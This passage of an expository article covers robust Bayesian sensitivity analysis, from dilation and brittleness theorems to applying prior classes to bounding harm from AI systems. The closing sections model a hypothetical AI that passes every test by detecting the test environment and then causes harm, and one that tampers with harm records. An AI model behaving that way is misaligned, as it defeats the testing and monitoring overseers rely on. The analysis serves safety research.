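Changing the updating rule is another option, but it has its own drawbacks. Gong and Meng compare the usual method, which applies Bayes' theorem to each member of the class, with Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule. The three often give incompatible answers, and the same observation can widen a range under one of the two alternatives and narrow it under the other. The usual method also cannot produce the reverse of dilation. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) shows that conditioning on an experiment with finitely many outcomes cannot narrow an event's range for every outcome, because the member that gives the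 event its highest probability beforehand must give it at least that probability after some outcome.

In *Time-slice Bayesianism as a potential solution to the problem of dilation*, Fischer (2025) proposes treating every probability as a function of a fundamental prior and all the evidence available at a given time. Fischer argues that this makes the supposed counterexamples much less convincing.

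### When the likelihood is known

The contamination class in the crack example allowed errors in the joint distribution of cracks and test results, so the test's accuracy was uncertain too. If the test's error rates are exact and only the probability of a crack is uncertain, a positive result multiplies the odds of a crack by 1.5 under every prior. The range then moves up from 0.35–0.65 to 0.45–0.74, instead of widening to 0.32–0.78. With two hypotheses and a known likelihood, both ends of the range always move in the same direction.

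With more hypotheses, dilation can still occur, but a known likelihood restricts it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld studied the class of priors that fixes the probabilities of several intervals and has no other constraints. They proved that data cannot dilate an interval if some possible result gives every value inside it a higher likelihood than every value outside.

In the six-interval example from Berger and O'Hagan, the expert gives the interval from 0 to 1 a probability of exactly 0.26. A reading of 1.5 widens this to a posterior range of 0.21 to 0.60. The interval does not dilate, however, because a reading of 0.5 would raise its probability to at least 0.34 under every prior in the class.

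Even very weak data can cause dilation. Suppose θ is a chance of success, and the expert divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals and gives each a probability of 0.1. After one success, the probability that θ is between 0.4 and 0.5 ranges from 0.074 to 0.109. After one failure, it ranges from 0.093 to 0.130. Both ranges include 0.1, so a single trial dilates the probability of this interval. By symmetry, it also dilates the probability of the interval from 0.5 to 0.6, but not of the other eight. If the expert uses more and narrower intervals, this happens to only one or two of them, so the affected part of the range shrinks.

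Wasserman and Seidenfeld did not know how often dilation affects the events that analysts care about. They concluded that robust Bayesians "should not worry" about dilation for now, but should not dismiss it. They knew of real cases, including one that Lavine had found when predicting observations from an exponential distribution.

### Credible intervals in large samples

Large samples cause a different kind of widening, even when the likelihood is exact. Return to the normal example, with base prior N(0, 2) and measurement variance 1, and suppose that n readings have an average of 1. The 95% credible interval under the base prior shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The lower probability of that interval depends on the class:

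| Lower posterior probability | n = 1 | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval under the base prior | (−0.93, 2.27) | (0.80, 1.19) | (0.980, 1.020) |
| Arbitrary contamination, ε = 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Unimodal contamination with mode 0, ε = 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Ratio bound k = 10 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Huber's formula explains the row for arbitrary contamination. As a function of θ, the density of the sample average has a peak of height 0.399√n. The interval always ends about two standard errors from the average, so a point mass just outside the interval has a likelihood of about 0.06√n. The marginal likelihood under the base prior instead settles at 0.220, the base prior's density near θ = 1, because the base prior spreads its mass over many values that the data rule out.

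At n = 10,000, the base prior contributes 0.9 × 0.220 = 0.198 to the total marginal likelihood, and the worst contamination contributes 0.1 × 5.90 = 0.590. The lower probability is therefore 0.95 × 0.198/(0.198 + 0.590) = 0.24. As n grows, it falls toward zero while the upper probability approaches one. Conflict between the prior and the data does not explain the widening range, because the average of 1 is unsurprising under the base prior at every sample size. Wasserman and Seidenfeld note that Pericchi and Walley reported the same effect in 1991.

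A ratio bound avoids the problem because it limits the odds of every event, however small. Requiring the contamination to be unimodal with its mode at 0 is even more effective here. A contamination that puts mass near θ = 1 must then also spread mass over the values between 0 and 1, so its density near 1 cannot grow with n.

The range for arbitrary contamination widens only because the interval shrinks. For a fixed interval, the lower probability approaches 1 as data accumulate, provided the sample average stays well inside the interval. With a sample average of 1, the lower probability that θ is between 0.5 and 1.5 is 0.36 after one reading, 0.95 after 25 and above 0.9999 after 100. A point mass outside this interval is at least 0.5 from the average, so its likelihood falls like √n × exp(−n/8), and the exponential soon outweighs √n. If the true value is 1, the average of a large sample will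 almost certainly be close enough to 1 for the lower probability to be close to 1 as well.

The range of the posterior mean under arbitrary contamination narrows as n grows, from a width of 0.25 at n = 1 to 0.12 at n = 100 and 0.03 at n = 10,000. The analyst therefore learns where θ is under every prior in the class, but it becomes less certain whether θ lies within two standard errors of the average.

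An analyst who wants a 95% guarantee over the whole class can use a longer interval. At n = 10,000, extending the interval 3.45 standard errors on each side of the average, rather than 1.96, raises the lower probability to 0.95. The required number of standard errors grows only like the square root of log n, so the longer interval still shrinks to a point as n grows.

### Sensitivity to small changes in the prior

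Local methods, which measure the effect of very small changes to the base prior, have a similar difficulty with large samples. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, define sensitivity as the distance between two posteriors divided by the distance between their priors, as the priors become almost identical. If the distance is total variation and the contamination can be arbitrary, the highest sensitivity is the largest likelihood divided by the marginal likelihood. Al-Labadi and Evans later used the same ratio to study prior-data conflict.

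This sensitivity grows like n^(k/2), where k is the dimension of the parameter, not a ratio bound. When k = 3, increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the sensitivity by about 1,000. Taken literally, this would mean that the prior matters more as data accumulate, the opposite of what statisticians expect.

Gustafson and Wasserman proved that removing point masses from the class does not stop the sensitivity from growing. It grows at the same rate even in a class that allows the density to change only by a tiny factor. Raising the prior density slightly in a very small region around the best-fitting value hardly changes the prior as a whole, but it changes the posterior much more, because the data have concentrated the posterior there. As the region shrinks, both changes approach zero, but their ratio does not.

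A conclusion can therefore be stable even when local sensitivity is high. Under a ratio bound, the range of posterior probabilities for a 95% interval is the same at every n, even though the local sensitivity measure grows without limit.

Gustafson and Wasserman recommend changing both the distance and the way of altering the prior. They measure distance with an f-divergence, which averages a convex function of the ratio between two densities (the Kullback-Leibler divergence is one example). They alter the prior by multiplying powers of π0 and q, π0^(1−ε) × q^ε, and rescaling the result, rather than taking a weighted average. They let q be any normal distribution. When the prior and likelihood are both normal, the resulting sensitivity falls like 1/n.

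The table below compares the two measures for a N(0, 1) prior and readings with variance 1. The first two rows are calculated from the formula for arbitrary contamination, and the last two give the values Gustafson and Wasserman report for their recommended measure.

| Measure and sample average | n = 5 | n = 20 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary contamination, average 1 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 16.5 |
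| Arbitrary contamination, average 4 | 1,925 | 9,333 | 27,677 |
| Recommended measure, average 1 | 0.314 | 0.104 | 0.023 |
| Recommended measure, average 4 | 3.774 | 1.397 | 0.313 |

Both measures are higher when the average is far from the prior mean, but only the recommended one falls as the sample grows. To interpret a value, Gustafson and Wasserman compare it with the values for samples whose average equals the prior mean. Such a sample gives 0.024 with 40 readings, so inference from 100 readings with an average of 1 is about as sensitive to the prior as inference from 40 readings whose average equals the prior mean.

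They consider the measure most useful for models with several unknowns, where it can show which part of the prior affects which conclusion. In their example with two correlated means and five observations, the posterior for one mean has a sensitivity of 0.314 to that mean's own prior and 0.077 to the other mean's prior. A nuisance parameter is one that the analyst needs for the model but has no interest in. High sensitivity to its prior would be a warning, because analysts usually choose such priors with less care.

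Sivaganesan (1996), in *Asymptotics of Some Local and Global Robustness Measures*, found that a different local measure behaves well under milder restrictions. This measure is the rate at which the posterior mean changes as ε rises from zero. If the densities of the contaminations have a common upper bound, the measure falls at least as fast as 1/√n. If their slopes also have a common bound, or if the contaminations are unimodal with a fixed mode, it falls like 1/n. The range of the posterior mean over the whole class shrinks at the same rates. In a published discussion of the paper, Ruggeri concluded that the class of priors was at fault, not local methods.

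With arbitrary contamination, the actual range shrinks to zero as n grows, but the local rate does not. In the normal example at n = 10,000, the rate is about 1.1. Linear extrapolation from that rate gives a shift of up to 0.11 in the posterior mean for a contamination of 0.1, but the largest possible shift is 0.015. The extrapolation fails because the contamination that moves the mean also comes to dominate the posterior, which limits how far it can move the mean.

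Gustafson and Wasserman acknowledge that a class can also be too small and understate the sensitivity. Their recommended measure has this weakness when the base prior is normal. Raising two normal densities to powers and multiplying them gives another normal density, so the measure covers only changes in the prior's mean and variance. It cannot detect the effect of heavier tails, which made the Cauchy and normal priors give such different results after a reading of 10.

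## Errors in the likelihood and the brittleness results

Most of the ranges so far are calculated as if the sampling model were exact. More data can correct a poor prior, but not a wrong sampling model. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, give the example of a statistician who fits a normal distribution to data that follow an exponential one. With a large sample, the estimated mean will be about right, but the probabilities of particular intervals may be badly wrong, and further data will only make the statistician more confident in them. If the exponential distribution has mean 1, the best-fitting normal distribution gives values above 4 a probability of 0.0013, when the correct figure is 0.018, and gives negative values, which never occur, a probability of 0.16.

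Pericchi thought that errors in the sampling model typically matter more than errors in the prior, but classes of likelihoods are hard to interpret. One reason, which Watson and Holmes mention, is that the parameter gets its meaning from the sampling model. For example, θ is both the mean and the median of an instrument's readings if the errors are symmetric, but it can be only one of them if the errors are skewed. An expert's quartiles for the median would then not describe the mean, so an analyst who changes the likelihood may have to change the prior too.

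Ruggeri lists several ways to build a class of likelihoods. A parametric class adds a parameter that controls the shape of the error distribution. For example, the family Box and Tiao proposed in 1962 ranges from nearly uniform through normal to double exponential. Neighborhood classes apply contamination or density-ratio bounds to the sampling distribution, or put bounds directly on the likelihood function.

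### Two likelihoods for the same reading

The simplest class contains just two likelihoods. In 2000, Shyamalkumar compared a normal likelihood with variance 1 and a Cauchy likelihood with the same median and quartiles. The base prior was N(0, 1) and ε was 0.1. Ruggeri reproduces the resulting ranges of the posterior mean, for arbitrary contaminations and for contaminations that are symmetric and unimodal about zero:

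| Reading | Likelihood | Arbitrary contamination | Symmetric unimodal contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Normal | 0.93 to 1.45 | 0.97 to 1.12 |
| 2 | Cauchy | 0.86 to 1.38 | 0.86 to 1.02 |
| 4 | Normal | 1.85 to 4.48 | 1.96 to 3.34 |
| 4 | Cauchy | 0.52 to 3.30 | 0.57 to 1.62 |
| 6 | Normal | 2.61 to 8.48 | 2.87 to 5.87 |
| 6 | Cauchy | 0.20 to 5.54 | 0.33 to 2.88 |

Direct calculation at x = 6 confirms the Cauchy figures but gives normal maxima of 8.61 and 5.98. The difference does not affect the comparison.

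At x = 6, the posterior mean under the base prior is 3 with the normal likelihood and 0.36 with the Cauchy. Normal errors almost never reach 6, so the analyst has to conclude that θ is well above zero. Cauchy errors of that size are fairly common, so the analyst can discount the reading and stay close to the prior. A heavy-tailed prior instead lets the analyst discount the prior and stay close to the reading.

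With symmetric unimodal contamination, the ranges under the two likelihoods barely overlap at x = 6. An analyst who reported only the range of 2.87 to 5.87 would miss nearly all the values possible under the Cauchy likelihood. At x = 2, the choice of likelihood makes little difference.

Pericchi preferred to deal with such doubts by model selection, but the comparison between models can depend heavily on the prior. Under the base prior, a reading of 6 is 185 times as probable with the Cauchy likelihood as with the normal. If a tenth of the prior mass moves to θ = 6, the ratio falls to 1.3. Repeated readings are needed to tell whether a surprising value means that the prior is wrong or that the instrument sometimes makes large errors, because an instrument with normal errors would keep giving values near 6.

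### Bounds around the sampling model

Lavine put density bands around both the prior and the sampling model. In the main example, waiting times are approximately exponential with unknown rate θ, and the base prior has density exp(−θ). After one waiting time of 1, the base analysis gives the next one a probability of 0.444 of exceeding 1. Lavine then let the prior density, the density of each exponential distribution, or both vary between b and 1/b times their stated values. The highest predicted probabilities are:

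| b | Band around the prior only | Band around the sampling model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.465 | 0.497 | 0.517 |
| 0.5 | 0.573 | 0.754 | 0.829 |
| 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.979 | 0.994 |

Lavine's printed table swaps the labels for the two bands, but the text correctly states that small errors in the sampling model matter more. These errors affect the prediction by changing how strongly the observed time supports each rate, which has much the same effect as changing the prior. They also change the chance that the next time exceeds 1 for any given rate.

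The effect grows with the sample, because each observation has its own error and the errors multiply. In the normal example, suppose the sampling density at each reading could be off by a factor of 0.9 or 1/0.9. For n readings, this is equivalent to a ratio bound of (1/0.81)ⁿ on the prior. The lower posterior probability of the 95% interval is 0.94 for one reading, 0.70 for ten, 0.22 for twenty and less than 0.001 for fifty. Even with unlimited data, the posterior mean can lie anywhere within 0.65 of the sample average. With a fixed ratio bound on the prior alone, that range shrinks to a point.

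The extreme sampling densities jump up or down exactly at the observed values, which looks unreasonable. Lavine found that requiring continuous densities would not change the bounds, because a continuous density can rise and fall very steeply. Limits on steepness might help, but they are harder to specify and to compute with.

Lavine also defined closeness by the Lévy metric, which compares cumulative distribution functions. The highest predicted probability was then 1, whatever the first waiting time was. Each neighborhood contained a distribution with zero density at the observed time, so a tiny change to an unfavorable rate's distribution could rule out that rate. Lavine concluded that analysts should at least consider density bounds, which prevent this.

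### The brittleness theorems

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) proved far more general results of this kind in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*. They treat the whole distribution of the data as the unknown. An ordinary Bayesian model draws θ from the base prior and then generates the data from the distribution that θ specifies. Their class of priors allows small errors in this second step. For each θ, the data may instead come from any distribution within a distance α of the specified one.

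The brittleness results use either total variation or the Prokhorov metric as the distance between distributions. Under the Prokhorov metric, two distributions are also close if moving the mass of one a short way produces the other. The data have finite precision, so the analyst learns only that each observation lies within δ of its recorded value.

By the theorem, for any α, however small, the posterior range runs from the lowest to the highest value the base prior allows, provided δ is small enough. This holds for any quantity of interest, any number of observations and any data. The main condition is that the probability of each recorded value goes to zero as the precision improves, which is true of most continuous models.

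In the normal example with base prior N(0, 2), suppose the instrument's display has three decimal places and shows 1.000. The posterior probability that θ exceeds 3 is 0.2%. Now suppose a fault makes the display skip 1.000 and show 1.001 instead whenever θ is 3 or less.

A sound display would show 1.000 at most 0.04% of the time for any θ, so the fault changes no event's probability by more than 0.0004. But the faulty display can show 1.000 only if θ exceeds 3, so after a reading of 1.000 the posterior probability that θ exceeds 3 is 100% instead of 0.2%. Another 99 readings near 1 would not change this, because the reading of 1.000 would still be impossible for any θ of 3 or less. A similar fault could make it certain that θ is below −3. If the display had more decimal places, an even smaller change to the model would have the same effect.

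The problem does not arise when there are only a few possible outcomes. Owhadi and Scovel describe a bag with 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair one is 0.910. If the other coins actually land tails 51% of the time, the correct probability is 0.925. Heads has a large probability for every coin, so a small error cannot change that probability by a large factor.

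Another theorem concerns partly specified priors. Suppose the data come from an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and the analyst specifies a joint prior for its first k moments (the averages of X, X² and so on). This fixes the prior for the mean exactly, yet the posterior expectation of the mean can be anything from 0 to 1 if the data are precise enough.

The published bound can require extreme precision. For one observation and a uniform prior on the moments, it guarantees an upper value above 0.9 only if δ is below about 10⁻⁶ for k = 1 and below 10⁻²³ for k = 5. Brittleness may also occur at larger δ, but Owhadi and Scovel acknowledge that for a fixed δ it may disappear once k is large enough.

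### Whether the worst cases matter

One objection is that the fault in the display depends on the reading. Someone who had to name the skipped number before the measurement would almost certainly name the wrong one. Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst priors always depend on the data, so accepting this objection would mean rejecting robust Bayesian analysis altogether. They describe brittleness as an extreme form of dilation. They also argue that excluding only priors that depend "too much" on the data would be circular if the amount of brittleness determines how much is too much.

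An analyst can decide which faults matter, without circularity, by asking how often a fault specified in advance would mislead them. The skipped number would do so in at most 0.04% of measurements. Putting a tenth of the prior mass at θ = 3.60 would noticeably affect the answer for a wide range of readings. An analyst could reasonably worry about the prior mass and ignore the skipped number, although both produce extreme posterior answers for some data.

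Critics also object that the worst models make the observed data improbable, but this is true of only some faults. The skipping display shows 1.000 about 470 times less often than a sound one when θ follows the base prior. But suppose a display with five decimal places sticks at 1.00000 one time in a hundred whenever θ exceeds 3. A display of 1.00000 is then 88 times as probable as under the original model, and the posterior probability that θ exceeds 3 is 99%. Comparing marginal likelihoods would favor the faulty model, so the analyst needs to know something about the instrument to reject it.

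Owhadi and Scovel tested this second objection by admitting only distributions that give the observed data a probability within a factor c of a reference value. The prior upper bound on the probability that an observation exceeds 3/4 was 0.5. The posterior upper bound was 0.8 for c = 2 and 0.99 for c = 10. A ratio bound of c² would give the same values, since the probabilities that two admissible distributions give the data can differ by that factor. With c = 1, every admissible distribution gives the data the same probability, so the range does not widen, but the analyst learns nothing from the data.

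The papers on brittleness conclude that learning and robustness conflict. This is true for the class they study, which leaves open which distributions fit the data well. The conflict does not extend to classes that vary only the prior, because learning is possible with a known likelihood and a fixed ratio bound.

Owhadi and Scovel later studied robustness without fixing the data before taking the worst case. They asked how much a small change to the prior alters the distribution of posteriors over repeated samples, and found that the effect can still be large. This can happen, for example, when the changed prior gives no probability to a small region around the true parameter value. In the discussion of their online summary, Christian Hennig replied that Bayesians can avoid priors that exclude a serious candidate. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that this works if the parameter space is bounded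 and contains the truth, but argued that even a smooth, ordinary-looking prior is not robust in this sense if the model is misspecified.

### Stability when the likelihood is right at the observed data

Sprungk (2020) proved in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* that small changes to the prior or the likelihood have limited effects on the posterior, which seems to contradict the brittleness theorems. The bounds assume that the likelihood is scaled to have a maximum of 1, and they depend on Z, its average over the base prior. Moving the prior a total-variation distance d from the base prior moves the posterior by at most 2d/Z. Changing the likelihood instead moves the posterior by at most 1/Z times the average change in the log-likelihood over the base prior, as long as the changed likelihood does not exceed 1.

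The factor 1/Z is the ratio of the highest likelihood to the marginal likelihood. Al-Labadi and Evans also used this ratio to measure sensitivity to contamination. In the normal example, the ratio is 7.8 at x = 3, so changing the prior by 0.001 in total variation can change a posterior probability by at most 0.016. At x = 10, the bound is too large to be useful. Sprungk emphasizes that sensitivity also grows as the posterior becomes more concentrated.

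The likelihood results are compatible with brittleness because they define closeness differently. Owhadi and colleagues call two sampling models close if, for every θ, they give similar probabilities to all possible data. Sprungk calls two likelihoods close if they agree at the observed data, on average over θ. The skipping display is close to the original in Owhadi and colleagues' sense, since it differs only in a reading that rarely occurs. It is infinitely far from the original in Sprungk's sense, because the log-likelihood of the observed reading is minus infinity for every θ up to 3.

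Sprungk's results are therefore useful when the analyst can bound the error at the observed data, for instance when a computer model approximates a known physical equation. They do not help when the instrument has an unknown fault. The results on priors are consistent with the theorem about moments, because the set of priors with given moments extends far beyond a small neighborhood of any one prior.

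### Using the data less exactly

Brittleness depends on treating the recorded data as exact. Miller and Dunson's *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* (2015) instead obtains a "coarsened" posterior by conditioning on the event that the observed distribution of the data lies close to one the model could have produced.

Suppose the analyst has a single reading and uses only the fact that the display was between 0.95 and 1.05. The skipping fault then has no effect, because 1.000 and 1.001 both lie in that interval. The sticking fault raises the probability that θ exceeds 3 from 0.2% to about 1%, rather than to 99%. Owhadi and Scovel likewise found that sufficiently coarse data restore robustness but somewhat reduce the ability to converge on the truth.

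When Miller and Dunson measure closeness by relative entropy (Kullback-Leibler divergence), they can approximate the coarsened posterior by raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. This makes the method easy to use with standard software. In the normal example, a power of 0.1 makes 100 readings count as 10, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.31 instead of 0.10.

If the sampling model is correct, the analyst has thrown away most of the information. The method also produces a single posterior rather than a range, and the analyst has to choose the amount of coarsening, just as with ε. With a fixed power, the posterior still shrinks to a point as the sample grows, so the power would have to fall with sample size to represent an error that more data cannot remove.

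### Neighborhoods around the posterior

Watson and Holmes instead start from the posterior, without separating errors in the prior from errors in the likelihood. They consider every distribution whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior is at most C, find the highest expected loss of each possible action over that set, and look for actions that remain acceptable. Economists, notably Hansen and Sargent, had developed the same approach from engineering methods for controlling uncertain systems. The analysis needs to cover only the unknowns that affect the loss, so it is practical for large models where a class of priors would be hard to specify. Analysts also don't have to reinterpret the prior whenever the likelihood changes.

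For a normal posterior with standard deviation s, the distributions in the set have means up to s√(2C) away from the posterior mean. With C = 0.1, the mean in the normal example can shift by up to 0.37 after one reading, but by only 0.045 after 100.

A published reply, *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016), objects that a concentrated posterior looks robust even when the model is badly wrong. It suggests that neighborhoods based on the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation, might behave differently, but says this is far from certain. A total-variation neighborhood of radius 0.1 would allow probabilities to change by up to 0.1 at any sample size but would put no limit on the posterior mean.

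The objection is serious if an instrument has a constant bias. Suppose it reads 0.5 too high, the true θ is 0.5, and 100 readings average 1. The set with C = 0.1 contains means from 0.95 to 1.04, all far above the true value. To include 0.5, the analyst would need a C of about 12 after 100 readings and about 1,250 after 10,000, so C would have to grow in proportion to the number of readings.

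## Sizing a set of world models used to bound harm from AI

If an AI system behaves differently in tests than in use, safety tests can mislead no matter how many are run. Some researchers therefore want to supplement testing with a calculated bound on the probability that a system causes harm. The calculation needs a world model, which is a hypothesis, or a set of weighted hypotheses, about how the system's actions affect its environment. Nobody knows the correct world model, so the analyst has to decide how wide a set of models to consider.

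### Verifying a system against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general proposal. A world model describes what would happen if the AI system produced a given output, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification or calculates an upper bound on the probability that it does not. One of the paper's examples is a system that screens requests for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, the specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help produce a pathogen, and the verifier checks that the risk from each accepted sequence is below a limit.

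In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a world model returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next for each state of the world and each action. The set can contain a single distribution or be a credal set. Human behavior is hard to model both accurately and intelligibly, so they suggest listing a class of possible behaviors without assigning probabilities and checking the specification for each one. They also allow a probability distribution over world models. An analyst who doubts that distribution could replace it with a class of priors and report the highest probability of harm over the class.

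The proposal gives no rule for the size of any of these sets. Under the proposal, the world model should cover all relevant effects and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. It comes closest to a number in a remark about long tasks. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe under the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

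This counts any error in the model as harmful, which amounts to allowing arbitrary contamination at every step. The allowance for harm grows quickly with the number of steps. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is only 0.37, and raising it to 0.99 requires an ε of about 0.00001. The remark takes ε as given, so the analyst still has to find evidence that the error rate is that low.

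### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out one kind of verifier in detail. The verifier starts with a prior over theories of the world, each of which gives a probability of harm for any action the AI system might take. It then takes the highest harm probability among the theories that remain plausible, rather than the posterior average, and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

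A parameter α determines which theories count as plausible. The verifier ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. Suppose there are four theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Share of the mass down to its rank | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
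| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

With α = 0.1, only theories A and B remain in the set, and the bound on harm is 0.02. With α = 0.05, the set also includes theory C, and the bound rises to 0.5. With α = 0.01, the bound is 0.9. The ordinary posterior average is 0.065, so the bound at α = 0.1 is less cautious than averaging.

The guarantee requires α to be smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The true theory then stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, and whenever it is in the set, the bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof uses the same ratio of marginal likelihood to likelihood as Walley's theorem about false rejections. In Walley's contamination class, however, each hypothesis has a probability of at least ε under some prior in the class. Here there is only one prior,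 and we can't tell how much probability it gives the true theory without knowing which theory is true. If that probability is zero, the guarantee does not apply.

This rule sizes the set from an acceptable error rate, but it is hard to use. In the paper's experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions whose rewards depend on ten unknown binary digits, and an "explosion" ends the episode if a reward is too high. Each of the 1,024 combinations of digits is a theory, and all start equally probable. A 95% guarantee therefore needs an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. In a realistic problem with vastly more theories, α would have to be far smaller.

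Bengio and colleagues tried a range of values for α instead. With α near zero, the verifier rejected almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little reward, while explosions were frequent with α near one because the verifier rarely rejected anything. When α was large, the bound exceeded the true probability of harm more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because it overestimated the risk of fairly safe actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the bound was usually too low when α was large.

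### The proposals in 2025 and 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its priorities but notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

The largest practical effort, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has changed direction. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*). ARIA (2025) explained that it changed the plan because frontier models had improved faster than the programme's designers expected. The agency cancelled Technical Area 2, one of the programme's main parts. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes the continuing mission as a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI, with early applications likely in cybersecurity and microelectronics.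 Such digital systems are easier to describe completely than a society or an ecosystem, so an incomplete world model should be less of a problem there.

Bengio's own work moved toward a single posterior. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe "Scientist AI", a system that estimates the probability that statements about the world are true and has no goals of its own. A guardrail withholds any output whose predicted odds of harm exceed those of abstaining by more than a set amount. Their main theorem is that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides harm.

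That theorem measures safety against the Bayesian posterior, not the true state of the world. It does not cover whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards, and the authors acknowledge that a bad prior or insufficient data can make the posterior wrong. A class of priors would address this gap. The system is still in development. In July 2026, LawZero (2026), the organization Bengio co-leads, announced a donation of computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components.

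*Epistemic Traps* (2026) raises a similar objection to the original proposal, that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the class of world models is fundamentally wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that any strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also recommended monitoring the system in use for signs that the model is inaccurate and keeping a backup ready to take over, which helps if those signs appear before the harm occurs.

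### A thousand test runs without a failure

The following calculation, which is not from these papers, shows how much the bound depends on what the set allows. Suppose an AI system completes 1,000 test runs without a failure. The analyst assumes that each run fails independently with the same unknown probability r, and uses a uniform base prior for r between 0 and 1.

The likelihood of the record is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰. The marginal likelihood, its average over the uniform prior, is 1/1,001. The posterior probability that r is at least 1% is 0.99¹⁰⁰¹, or about 0.00004.

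When ε = 0.1, suppose the contamination can be any distribution over failure rates. Among rates of at least 1%, a rate of exactly 1% fits the record best, and the record's probability at that rate is 0.000043. Huber's formula then gives an upper probability of about 0.005 for r ≥ 1%. With a ratio bound of 10 instead, the upper probability is about 0.0004. Under both classes, the failure rate is probably below 1%.

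Every prior so far assumes that a test run and a run in actual use have the same chance of failure. The contamination can also include a hypothesis H under which the system behaves perfectly in every test and later causes harm. Dalrymple and colleagues mention one way this could happen, in which the system detects features that occur only in the test environment. H gives the clean record a probability of 1. If the base prior omitted H and all the contamination goes to it, the posterior probability of H is

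0.1 / (0.9/1,001 + 0.1) = 0.99.

Under a ratio bound, by contrast, the probability of H stays at zero.

Neither answer describes how worried anyone should be. The 0.99 is large because the uniform prior made a clean record very unlikely. It gives a probability of one half to failure rates above 50%, so H explains the record about 1,000 times better. More testing makes the contrast more extreme. The table also shows a second base prior, held by a developer who has already fixed the known faults and gives 90% probability to a failure rate of zero, with the other 10% spread uniformly:

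| Failure-free runs | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability of r ≥ 1%, uniform prior alone | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.00004 |
| Upper probability of H, uniform base prior, ε = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Upper probability of H, developer's base prior, ε = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The developer's prior gave the record almost as high a probability as H did, so the upper probability of H stays close to ε. It cannot fall below ε, because H gives the record probability 1 and no base prior can give it more. Passing these tests therefore never counts against H. The lower probability of H is zero throughout, because the class also contains the base prior.

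Bengio and colleagues described a closely related pair of theories in 2024. Under one theory, the data show harm whenever it occurs, and under the other, only when the recording process registers it. Both theories predict the same data until the recording process first fails, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value until then. A small enough α keeps both in the set, so the verifier can treat tampering with the records as a harm before it happens. This requires a prior that includes both theories.

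Including H explicitly also makes a ratio bound useful. Suppose the base prior gives H a probability of 0.001 and the rest of the prior predicts the clean record with near certainty. The posterior probability of H is then 0.001, and a ratio bound of 10 raises it to at most 0.01. But if the rest of the prior is uniform over failure rates, the posterior probability is 0.50 and the upper probability under the same bound is 0.91. The analyst therefore needs a prior that includes both H and a realistic account of why an honest system would pass the tests.

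Only evidence that H does not predict can lower its probability. Suppose a separate inspection would expose 90% of systems that fit H and never raise a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the upper probability of H with ε = 0.1 falls from about 0.10 to 0.011. One such inspection lowers the upper probability more than any number of further passes on the original tests would. However, the 90% is part of the likelihood, and the brittleness results give reason to be careful with it. If the inspection would expose only half of such systems, the upper probability falls only to 0.053.

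### Road tests of autonomous vehicles

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have faced a milder version of this problem for years. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor specifies only a few features of the prior that the evidence supports, and finds the least favorable posterior answer among all priors with those features. The assessor does not have to choose a base prior or ε. The class resembles those that fix a few quantiles and leave the rest of the prior unspecified.

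Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to fatal accidents in autonomous vehicles. Human drivers in the United States had about 10.9 fatalities per billion miles in 2013. The example supposes that a manufacturer aims for a rate 100 times lower. The assessor's prior must satisfy two constraints:

- It gives a stated probability, such as 0.9, to the vehicle's having reached that engineering goal. Evidence could come from simulation and from verification of simpler safety subsystems.
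- It gives no probability to rates below one fatality per 10¹⁵ miles, because even perfect software cannot prevent every mechanical failure.

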